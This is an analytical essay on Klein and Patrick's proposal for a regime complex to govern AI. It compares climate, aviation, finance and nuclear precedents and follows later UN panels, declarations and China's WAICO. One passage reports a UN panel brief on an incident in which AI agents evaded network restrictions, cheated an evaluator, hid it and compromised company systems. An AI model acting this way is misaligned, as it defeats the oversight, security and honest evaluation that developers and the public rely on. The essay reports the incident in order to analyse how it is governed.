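# Klein and Patrick's Proposal for a Global Regime Complex to Govern AI

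## The case for many institutions instead of one

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* is a working paper by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, published on 21 March 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington. Klein and Patrick argue that governments should expect many overlapping institutions to govern AI, with none in charge of the rest, rather than one world body. Scholars of international relations call this arrangement a "regime complex". The paper is partly a forecast and partly advice to policymakers. It names organisations that could take on AI work and others that could serve as models, but it contains no draft charter, budget or voting rule.

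The idea of a single global body for AI had prominent backers in 2023. That May, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for "superintelligence". The IAEA is the UN-linked body that promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects for diversion to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea the next month. Less than a year later, according to Klein and Patrick, the search for a single solution had faded. Their main evidence is the December 2023 interim report of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts appointed by Guterres. The group assumed that there would be several global AI institutions but left open how closely they should work together. Klein and Patrick also cite the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, in which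 governments looked to existing international forums for further cooperation.

"Faded" is probably too strong. In *Global AI governance*, a policy paper from the same spring, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) were responding to what they saw as growing calls for ambitious new institutions. The evidence supports the narrower claim that officials who had to plan for AI governance were already planning for more than one forum.

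### What a regime complex is

In this literature, a regime is a set of rules, norms and decision procedures that states accept on some subject. Raustiala and Victor (2004) coined "regime complex" in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* to mean "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They studied the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and genes, which no single treaty settles. Five international regimes affect it, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological Diversity. Different groups of states and officials shaped each regime. Raustiala and Victor expected that in a regime complex, negotiators would have to fit new rules around old ones, and governments would go "forum shopping", taking an issue to whichever institution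 is most likely to give the result they want. They also expected rules to contradict one another where regimes meet, so negotiators would often write them broadly and states would work out the contradictions later, in practice.

Alter and Raustiala (2018) argue in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* that the absence of hierarchy is the most important feature of regime complexes. Within a country, a court, legislature or election can usually settle which of two conflicting rules prevails, but this is much harder between countries. The UN Charter claims supremacy over other treaties, the EU's Court of Justice claims it for European law and human rights obligations, and nobody has the agreed authority to choose between them. Competition among overlapping bodies can lead to turf battles or a settled division of labour, and the structure alone does not determine which.

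Klein and Patrick use the example of climate change, which is governed by many institutions, none of which has authority over the others. They include treaties (the UN's 1992 climate convention and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer), a scientific panel (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change), funds such as the Green Climate Fund, UN agencies such as the World Meteorological Organization, and the World Bank's climate programmes. They also include small groups of states such as the G20, a coalition of cities called C40, and a coalition of financial firms.

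*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011), the source of the example, describes a regime complex as a loosely connected group of institutions, between the extremes of a single integrated institution and a set of unconnected ones. A draft presented in 2010 gives examples. The Kyoto Protocol put no obligations on developing countries and the United States never ratified it, so much of the effort took place outside it. The G20 agreed in 2009 to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. The World Bank went ahead with a fund against deforestation while UN talks on the same subject stalled. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty about a different problem, had by some estimates done more than Kyoto to limit warming gases.

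Klein and Patrick offer three explanations for why climate governance is spread across many institutions. "Climate change" is really many problems, which need different solutions. States that had built small clubs to suit themselves saw too little gain in negotiating a broader arrangement. And existing institutions are hard to rebuild. All three explanations apply fairly easily to AI.

Klein and Patrick treat cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers left its governance extremely fragmented. They expect the same divisions to affect AI. They describe the American approach to the digital world as market-driven, the European as rights-driven and the Chinese as state-driven. They also note that leadership elections at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency in this field, have become increasingly contentious.

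### Four tasks, three arguments and two drawbacks

Klein and Patrick's regime complex would have four tasks. It should give governments and the public an authoritative account of AI's abilities and possible consequences. It should set common standards for developing and using AI, and bring national regulations closer together. It should spread access to the technology and its benefits, above all to low- and middle-income countries. It should also promote collective security, which includes deterring destabilising uses of AI and preparing for any existential risk from artificial general intelligence.

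Klein and Patrick call the system "multi-multilateral", meaning it has several groupings, each with its own members. A UN agency open to every state might handle one job. A "minilateral" group, a small, selected set of states, might handle another. Some work might go to a "multistakeholder" body, where companies and civil society have a formal role beside governments. Klein and Patrick expect a few of these institutions to be new, but more often they expect existing ones to extend their mandates to AI.

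Klein and Patrick first argue that a regime complex suits AI because it divides the labour. Governments need to make progress on several fronts at once, from understanding the science to regulating military use, and Klein and Patrick think separate institutions can do this better than one. Their second argument is that policymakers can choose who takes part according to the issue, the competence of those involved and the state of geopolitics. Some questions need everyone, while on others a coalition that shares values or has the relevant technology can act sooner. Finally, they argue that a complex can make progress without treaties. Negotiating and ratifying a convention is slow, and for many AI issues they think it impossible in the short and medium term. They therefore expect nonbinding declarations and norms to come first, which organisations can absorb into their work and revise as the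 technology changes.

Some of these arguments against a single body are weaker than others. One organisation can have several departments. It can also do without a treaty, as the Financial Stability Board does. The Board, which Klein and Patrick discuss, coordinates financial regulators under a memorandum of understanding among its members. Selective membership is the advantage that would be hardest for a universal organisation to match, so the case for many institutions depends mostly on it.

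Klein and Patrick admit that a regime complex has two drawbacks. Without an authoritative institution, or even one that coordinates the others, it can leave gaps, duplicate work and pursue conflicting aims, and governments become harder to hold to account. To address this, they propose that countries negotiate shared principles and norms from the start.

This would probably not be enough, since countries have already negotiated many principles. Klein and Patrick later observe that declarations from the G7, UNESCO, China's foreign ministry and others use the same adjectives ("trustworthy", "safe", "fair"), and that this unanimity hides real differences in domestic regulation. For example, Roberts and colleagues note that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but the EU takes this to imply bans on facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, permits technology that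 recognises ethnicity.

The other drawback is rivalry. A government that dislikes an institution can turn to another forum or set up a competitor, and Klein and Patrick think strategic adversaries such as the United States and China are especially prone to do so. They propose to temper this with wider participation on some issues, and they commend Britain for inviting China to the 2023 summit. But this remedy conflicts with their strongest argument. Selective membership is attractive partly because it lets governments leave a rival out, yet exclusion gives the rival a reason to build an alternative. Klein and Patrick list considerations for deciding whom to include, but they give no rule for when inclusion should take priority.

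### Better, or only likelier?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) discussed many of the same issues four years earlier in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, using the same concept. They examined the history of other international regimes to see when centralising is beneficial.

Two considerations favor a central body. The first is its power. The World Trade Organization's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Without a central body, contradictions can last a long time. The Montreal Protocol encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. The second is that a central body is cheaper to take part in. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements mean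 more travel, more reporting and more secretariats to fund, and the burden falls hardest on poorer states and civil society groups. Klein and Patrick don't include the cost of participation in their two drawbacks, which is surprising in a paper so concerned with developing countries.

Cihon and colleagues find that central institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that opened in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Central institutions can also be brittle. Lobbyists have only one body to capture, and the public failure of a flagship AI body could discredit better proposals that came after it. And the more an agreement demands, the fewer states will join. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement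 kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

Forum shopping, which Klein and Patrick count as a drawback, has had mixed results in this history. Rich countries used it to move intellectual property rules into the World Trade Organization over the protests of developing states. Campaigners used it to win a ban on landmines by taking the issue to a new forum. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation itself. A good body with a coherent mandate could be beneficial, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and recommended watching whether the various bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill the gaps.

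Roberts and colleagues concluded in 2024, much as Klein and Patrick do, that strengthening existing institutions is both more desirable and more realistic than creating new central ones. They are more critical of the existing AI regime complex, which they call "weak" because its members mostly work apart, despite some links (the G7's work on AI drew on the OECD's, for example). Working apart does little harm when institutions cover very different subjects, such as autonomous weapons and technical standards for business, but it does more when several bodies write competing principles. The evidence Roberts and colleagues present also bears on whether progress is possible without treaties. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, yet fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed, and the rest faced no consequences.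 Roberts and colleagues want an expert body to develop common goals, better information-sharing, and ways of resolving conflicts between institutions, which is more specific than a call for shared principles.

So is a complex better than a single institution, or is it merely what the world will get? Klein and Patrick make a good case for the second and a much weaker one for the first. The theorists whom they follow were careful here. In their 2010 draft Keohane and Victor grant that a comprehensive regime would probably be superior if it were legitimate, adaptive and effective. Their claim is only that a complex can beat any comprehensive regime that is politically feasible, and only if it meets six criteria:

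- coherence among its parts;
- accountability to states and publics;
- effectiveness, meaning suitable rules and reasonable compliance;
- determinacy, meaning rules clear enough to plan by;
- sustainability under political shocks;
- epistemic quality, which includes consistency with scientific knowledge and the capacity to revise the rules.

The climate complex of 1997 to 2008 did not score well on any of them. In the published article, Keohane and Victor saw little reason for optimism that the emerging complex would cut emissions fast enough to limit warming to two degrees. Klein and Patrick borrow the structure of the climate example but leave out this assessment, and they do not test their AI complex in a comparable way.

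Klein and Patrick think a single body is out of reach, chiefly because of the rivalry between the United States and China and the commercial race among companies, but these are also reasons to doubt that a complex will cohere. Cihon and colleagues note more generally that the underlying problem may be geopolitical, in which case no arrangement of institutions will solve it. They also mention an intermediate option, a central body for a limited set of high-risk uses such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare. The general arguments for a complex have less force against that option, so Klein and Patrick have to rely on their separate objections to an IAEA for AI. Patrick argued in 2014 for "good enough" global governance, and the phrase fits what the AI paper establishes, which is that a complex gives governments something useful to do in the meantime if they cannot agree on one institution.

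A regime complex need not be permanent. Keohane and Victor's January 2010 version of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* allows that the UN climate convention could still grow into an integrated regime if the main powers' preferences converged. In trade, a patchwork of agreements coalesced into the World Trade Organization over decades.

### The forecast of difficulty

Klein and Patrick expect the four tasks to advance at different rates. They regard science as the most urgent task and the most likely to succeed soon, since it is more technical than political, and they predicted that the world would move quickly to create an authoritative scientific body. Standards will take longer because the major players differ in political culture and values. As a result, some countries may move faster than others, with Western countries perhaps holding themselves to stricter rules than the UN can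 agree on.

Klein and Patrick expect benefit sharing to be difficult because developing countries have grown alienated from rich ones and technology companies worry about their intellectual property. But the geopolitical competition that obstructs agreement elsewhere could help here. Wealthy nations competing with China and Russia want the goodwill of developing countries, which gives those countries some leverage.

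Security is the hardest of the four, so Klein and Patrick expect the least from the complex in the area where a failure could do the most harm. They think governments may have to begin with codes of conduct, voluntary export controls and confidence-building measures (steps such as hotlines and exchanges of military information that make rivals less likely to misread each other). Wider agreement may be easier to reach on preparing for crises, including early warning of dangers that threaten everyone.

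## Scientific assessment and common standards

Klein and Patrick begin with science because they think governments need a shared account of what AI can do before they can cooperate on managing it. Private companies build most of the advanced systems and disclose too little about them. Several proposals for closing this information gap use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model.

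### How the climate panel writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 states now belong to it. It elects a bureau of scientists, who oversee each assessment and choose the authors. The authors serve as individuals and can come from universities, industry or civil society. They draft chapters from published research, and registered expert reviewers comment on the drafts. A second draft goes to both experts and governments. Governments then submit their last edits to the final draft and meet to approve the report. Thousands of scientists take part, and a cycle lasts six to seven years. The government stages lengthen the process but give the reports political weight, because a government that has approved a text cannot easily dismiss it.

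Klein and Patrick would make the AI panel policy-neutral like the IPCC, so it would assess evidence without telling governments what to do. Countries regulate AI so differently that a panel that favoured one policy would alienate many of them, and in 2024 there was too little research on AI's effects to support such a policy. The panel would also publish special reports on single subjects, as the IPCC did on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming. Klein and Patrick suggest one on the extent of existential risk from AI and another on how much the world invests in AI safety research.

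An AI panel would have to work faster, since a report that took six years would be out of date when it was published. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission from Oxford University, likewise observes that an AI panel differs from most scientific panels in its need for timely output. To save time, Klein and Patrick suggest dividing the work among separate panels. The Montreal Protocol has three, which cover scientific, technical and environmental questions about the ozone layer. Klein and Patrick would also add a horizon-scanning function to warn governments of new dangers between reports.

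Klein and Patrick also want the body to keep a registry of advanced civilian AI research, including recent breakthroughs. Their precedent is the Biosafety Clearing-House, through which countries share information on genetically modified organisms. But the clearing-house was set up under a treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, and they think treaties are out of reach for many AI issues. Without a legal duty to report, a registry would hold only what companies chose to disclose.

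The role of companies is the least settled part of the design. Klein and Patrick leave open whether companies should help run the assessment body or only supply authors, as they can at the IPCC. The body would need standing arrangements with the major developers to see their latest models, and presumably some of their scientists as authors. But its findings would feed into regulation of those companies, so governments may want the final say.

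### Two scientific bodies

When Klein and Patrick wrote, Britain had already commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair what became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. For the second report, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full discretion over the content, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They made no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report is therefore neutral on policy, like the IPCC's reports, but doesn't require government approval as they do.

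Klein and Patrick thought governments would probably turn this ad hoc project into a standing institution. Instead, the project continued and the UN set up a second body alongside it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus. The resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report.

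The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members include people from companies and civil society as well as academics, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. Each year the panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that synthesises existing research, and it can add thematic briefs. The panel's mandate excludes military AI. The resolution does not create a registry or give the panel a right to obtain information from companies.

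The consensus had broken down by the time the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States called for a recorded vote and described the panel as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

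The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began their terms in February 2026 and released their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. They completed it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The panel's central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI well but may not have clear evidence until it is too late to act.

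The panel's first thematic brief, on 21 September, concerned an incident at OpenAI that summer. According to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People had stopped these agents, but the panel warned that this did not guarantee people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be, and it offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, not recommendations. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control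 Came Together in 2026* (2026). This independence helps explain how the panel could assess the incident within about two months of its end.

The Tech Policy Press article *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the panel smoothed over disagreements it should have set out, and noted only that "no member endorses every point". It also objects that the panel relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities, despite warning about developers assessing their own systems. Klein and Patrick foresaw that access would be a problem, because a panel that can only synthesise existing research depends on whoever produces it.

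Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complain that the September brief treats a company's poor security and oversight as a technical puzzle about models. They think ordinary corporate liability is already sufficient grounds for action. The criticism is partly unfair, since the panel named neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release and has no mandate to prescribe liability rules. But it identifies a problem with policy neutrality, because the choice of which incident to study, and whether to describe it as a failure of alignment or of management, influences what governments think they should do about it.

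As forecast, scientific assessment moved first, and fairly fast. The Safety Report was already under way in March 2024, so its publication is weak evidence for the forecast, but the General Assembly created a universal panel within 17 months of that date. The paper's reason for optimism, that science is more technical than political, has held up less well. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, voted against the panel's membership and objected to its existence. The General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the session that opens in September 2027.

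Having two scientific bodies may be an advantage. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend overlap in AI governance by comparing it to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one fails. They expect duplicate efforts to serve as natural experiments, some of which will fail. The two AI assessments protect less against failure than this analogy suggests, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. But they have different sponsors, so the Safety Report could continue if the United States or another power disabled the UN panel.

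### Borrowing from aviation and shipping

Two UN agencies are the usual models for common standards. One is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in 1947 under a 1944 convention and has 193 member states. Government representatives and industry experts prepare its technical standards, and each state puts them into its own law. ICAO then audits the states but leaves oversight of airlines to them. It publishes the results of safety audits and shares those of security audits only with members. Members can suspend the voting power of a state that does not comply, and all are expected to close their airspace to an airline that breaks the rules.

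The International Maritime Organization (IMO), with 175 members, does similar work for shipping but has less power. Its audits of states were voluntary until 2016, and it still has no way to settle disputes and almost no means of enforcement.

The model is attractive for AI because AI companies also work across borders and want rules that fit together. A common minimum would also protect strict countries from being undercut by lax ones and give companies less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Klein and Patrick nevertheless have three objections to copying the model.

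Klein and Patrick argue first that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so no single agency could write rules for all its uses. This argument is convincing for AI in hospitals or aircraft, but less so for the development of the most advanced models. Kerry and colleagues note that until at least the end of 2024, only a few countries and large companies could afford to develop foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many applications run. An agency that dealt only with those developers would have a narrow remit. Auditing the states that supervise the developers, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does in aviation, might work quite well for such an agency.

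They also object that governments run ICAO and the IMO, whereas companies dominate AI. They point to two multistakeholder alternatives. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain name system, and governments only advise it. According to Kerry and colleagues, a US agency originally appointed ICANN's board, but after the US government gave up its role the board became accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet".

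Neither design transfers easily to AI. Kerry and colleagues point out that AI raises far more questions of public policy than domain names do, so governments need a larger role. The ILO's formula works because employers and workers are organised groups with opposing interests. AI companies have no obvious counterpart, and someone would have to decide who speaks for users, people who lose their jobs, or the public. Klein and Patrick recognise that allocating the seats is the main difficulty, but they propose no allocation.

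The remaining objection is that both agencies rest on treaties that almost every state has joined, and great-power rivalry makes another such treaty unlikely. This is the most persuasive objection, but it concerns whether the model is feasible now, not how well it would work.

### A UN floor and a smaller club

Klein and Patrick propose that existing agencies, rather than a single one, learn enough about AI to write rules for their own fields. The World Health Organization had begun to do this for health and the IAEA for nuclear power, and ICAO could follow for aviation. Technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the standards that let systems work together. The UN would add general principles, perhaps in a declaration modelled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding but led to binding treaties. Countries could also report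 their AI laws to a UN clearing-house, much as they report subsidies to the World Trade Organization.

Klein and Patrick expect these universal principles to be weak, so they treat them as a minimum. A club of advanced democracies, probably the G7, would set stricter standards and monitor compliance more closely, then invite others to join.

UN principles have proved easy to adopt. The General Assembly passed a resolution led by the United States on the day Klein and Patrick published their paper, and one led by China that July. Kerry and colleagues note that each country supported the other's resolution. The Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, showed how limited such agreement is. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares governments' statements at the meeting. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for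 AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statements from Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights.

The split does not match the one Klein and Patrick predicted between open and closed societies, because Japan is a G7 democracy and Uruguay is a developing country. Access to AI was the only theme on which commitments looked likely. As a further step, the resolution requires the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

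### What would play the banks' part?

The main precedent for the smaller club is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 created it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and its remit later grew to include the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has no treaty. It writes standards, checks each country's laws and regulators against them, and blacklists countries that do not cooperate. Private banks then penalize those countries by doing less business with them. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have since accepted the standards. Klein and Patrick suggest that a similar body could rate countries on AI, which would discourage companies from operating or investing where standards are low.

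Klein and Patrick do not explain why companies would respond as banks do. A regulator at home can punish a bank in London or New York for handling criminal money. The bank usually loses little by leaving a blacklisted country, while that country needs foreign banks to trade. Blacklisting therefore depends on an intermediary that the club's members regulate, that loses little by withdrawing, and that the target cannot easily replace.

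Publishing a list of countries with low standards is poorly suited to influencing AI developers. A developer that finds strict rules expensive may prefer a country with lax ones, and could use the list to choose one. Klein and Patrick themselves give this preference as a reason to harmonise regulation.

Suppliers of chips and computing power have more leverage. Klein and Patrick report that companies in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan design and produce more than 90% of specialised AI chips, so a country that lost access to them would struggle to replace them. But cutting off chips on the basis of a rating would amount to an export control, and China is one of the producers. Suppliers also cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

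Insurers might also encourage caution, and Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel's September brief includes suggestions for using them this way. Like banks, insurers have their own money at stake. But they can encourage caution only where the law makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause, because a company that nobody can sue has little need for insurance.

Membership is a harder problem than finding an intermediary. The FATF had the United States and its banks from the beginning. In September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI while other leaders at the UN were calling for stronger controls (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A club without the United States would have far less control over chips and computing power, and it would have to decide whether to put the United States on its list.

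Klein and Patrick warn that rivals may copy the method. The BRICS group, led by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, could issue its own standards and ratings, and companies would face two incompatible systems. Developing countries might see a Western club as another attempt to impose rules on them, so Klein and Patrick advise bringing in democracies from the Global South early, especially India.

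Competing forums exist. Ten days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai issued its own *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), which Xinhua released. Brookings concluded that *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But China has worked within the UN panel and Dialogue as well as holding its own meeting, and it is the United States that has objected to the universal forum, which differs from the pattern Klein and Patrick feared.

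### The rules that exist

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, completed a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in 2024. The UN created its scientific panel a year later, so scientific assessment did not precede rules in every forum. When Klein and Patrick wrote, negotiators were still arguing over whether the treaty should cover companies. They compromised by letting each party either apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from companies through other suitable measures.

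Klein and Patrick suggested that the G7 set up a body to assess how countries were carrying out its Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code from 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2025 the OECD instead opened a softer, voluntary scheme in which companies publish answers to questions about their own practices. This makes companies easier to compare, but governments and customers still have to take the answers largely on trust.

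Independent testing would help with that. After the 2023 summit in Britain, several governments founded institutes to evaluate advanced models, and these institutes formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. There, government specialists can develop shared testing methods. This work is the nearest equivalent in AI to the technical work ICAO does before adopting a standard.

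In the most recent step, governments and companies signed a joint declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository. This is close to the registry that Klein and Patrick wanted, but for test results instead of research. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation.

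The declaration is more multistakeholder than anything at ICAO because companies are full signatories, but it is much weaker as a club. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed that day. The promise to comply is only as demanding as the national standards behind it, and the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft is not a party. A future rating body could use published, comparable test results, but the commitments on evaluation and compliance carry no penalty for a country or company that fails to meet them.

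## Sharing access to AI and its benefits

A few advanced economies dominate both the development and the use of AI. When Klein and Patrick wrote, about 2.6 billion people, a third of the world's population, had no internet connection. Development agencies were already using AI to help people in poorer countries. For example, the UN Development Programme used it to speed up cash transfers in Togo and Bangladesh, and the UN refugee agency used it to forecast where displaced people in Somalia would move. Klein and Patrick want leading countries to share the technology itself, so that developing countries can build and adapt their own systems. That requires computing power, data, existing models, training and money. They also want donors to help governments write their own AI regulations.

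Klein and Patrick say that leading countries have a moral obligation to share AI, though they assert this more than they argue for it. Their more developed argument is practical: a formal commitment to share would be one way to repair relations with developing countries. Many of these countries came out of the COVID-19 pandemic thinking that rich nations were unreliable partners, and the climate crisis has reinforced that impression. The largest example Klein and Patrick give is a British-led programme with the United States, Canada and the Gates Foundation that committed $100 million to AI skills and computing power in Africa.

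### Vaccines and reactors

Klein and Patrick compare two models for sharing AI. The first comes from global health. The Gates Foundation, the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Bank founded Gavi in 2000 to expand vaccination in low-income countries. Gavi pools donors' money and uses it to negotiate prices with manufacturers or to share costs with governments. It can also promise money in advance, which kept manufacturers producing a malaria vaccine. National health ministries run the programmes alongside the World Health Organization. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, works similarly. Countries consult local groups and submit their own proposals, with a plan for carrying them out. The Fund then allocates the money, but keeps no staff in those countries.

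An AI fund on this pattern could pay for licences to commercial products, or for local data collection and computing power. Each government would set its own priorities. The fund could also pay for AI designed for problems that mainly affect poor countries, since companies have little commercial reason to develop it.

The health model's advance commitments should transfer to AI where a buyer can specify the product, such as a speech system for a language that companies have ignored. Negotiating prices matters less for AI models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Users still need computers, electricity and skilled staff, so a fund would have to cover running costs for years.

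The second model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, the five acknowledged nuclear powers pledge to pursue disarmament and share civilian technology. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to help one another, especially developing countries, with equipment, materials and information. Recipients must accept safeguards, which check that they do not divert material to weapons. The IAEA also runs a fuel bank that provides low-enriched uranium to members that have safeguards in place and cannot get it elsewhere.

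In the AI version, countries would receive models, computing power or money if they met safety standards and refrained from certain kinds of development and use. Klein and Patrick do not say which kinds.

Klein and Patrick expect donors to attach moderate conditions. Donors will want some, because AI can destabilise a country in ways that vaccines cannot. But the conditions will be less strict than the nuclear ones, because the link between a reactor and a catastrophic weapon is clearer than the link between most AI and any comparable harm. Their example is the British-led programme, which supports "sound regulatory frameworks" as well as skills and computing. This is quite a weak example of a condition, since helping a government to write rules is different from withholding money until it does.

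### The other supplier

Klein and Patrick object to the nuclear model mainly because its conditions depended on recipients having no other supplier. Fear of mutual destruction led the United States and the Soviet Union to restrict nuclear material, so countries that wanted civilian nuclear energy had to accept strict terms. But the United States and China may not even agree on which uses of AI are dangerous. If the West insists on strict conditions, a country can turn to China, which has traditionally attached fewer political conditions to its aid.

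Klein and Patrick simplify the history somewhat. Countries that exported nuclear technology set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 to agree on common guidelines, which they would hardly have needed if buyers had only one seller. So conditions can survive with several suppliers if the suppliers agree on them. For AI, that would require an agreement between the United States and China.

Events have moved in the other direction. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, ChinaTechNews'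 *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 members. Sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Iran and Belarus, but also Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya. Klein and Patrick had urged Western countries to work with democracies in the Global South, several of which have now joined this Chinese-led body. India, which they singled out as an important partner, was not among the 37.

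WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. China became the first country to ratify the agreement in November 2026, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* for the state news agency Xinhua. A foreign ministry spokesman was still talking then about preparing the organisation and putting it into operation, so although WAICO has a treaty and members, it has almost no record.

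It mainly offers developing countries training, technical cooperation and joint research. SESEC also describes a service for matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and support for shared open-source software. President Xi Jinping made the most specific promise, pledging 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If those 1,000 places a year were split evenly among the other 37 members, each would get about 27, which would help a ministry or a university department but would not by itself give a country an AI industry.

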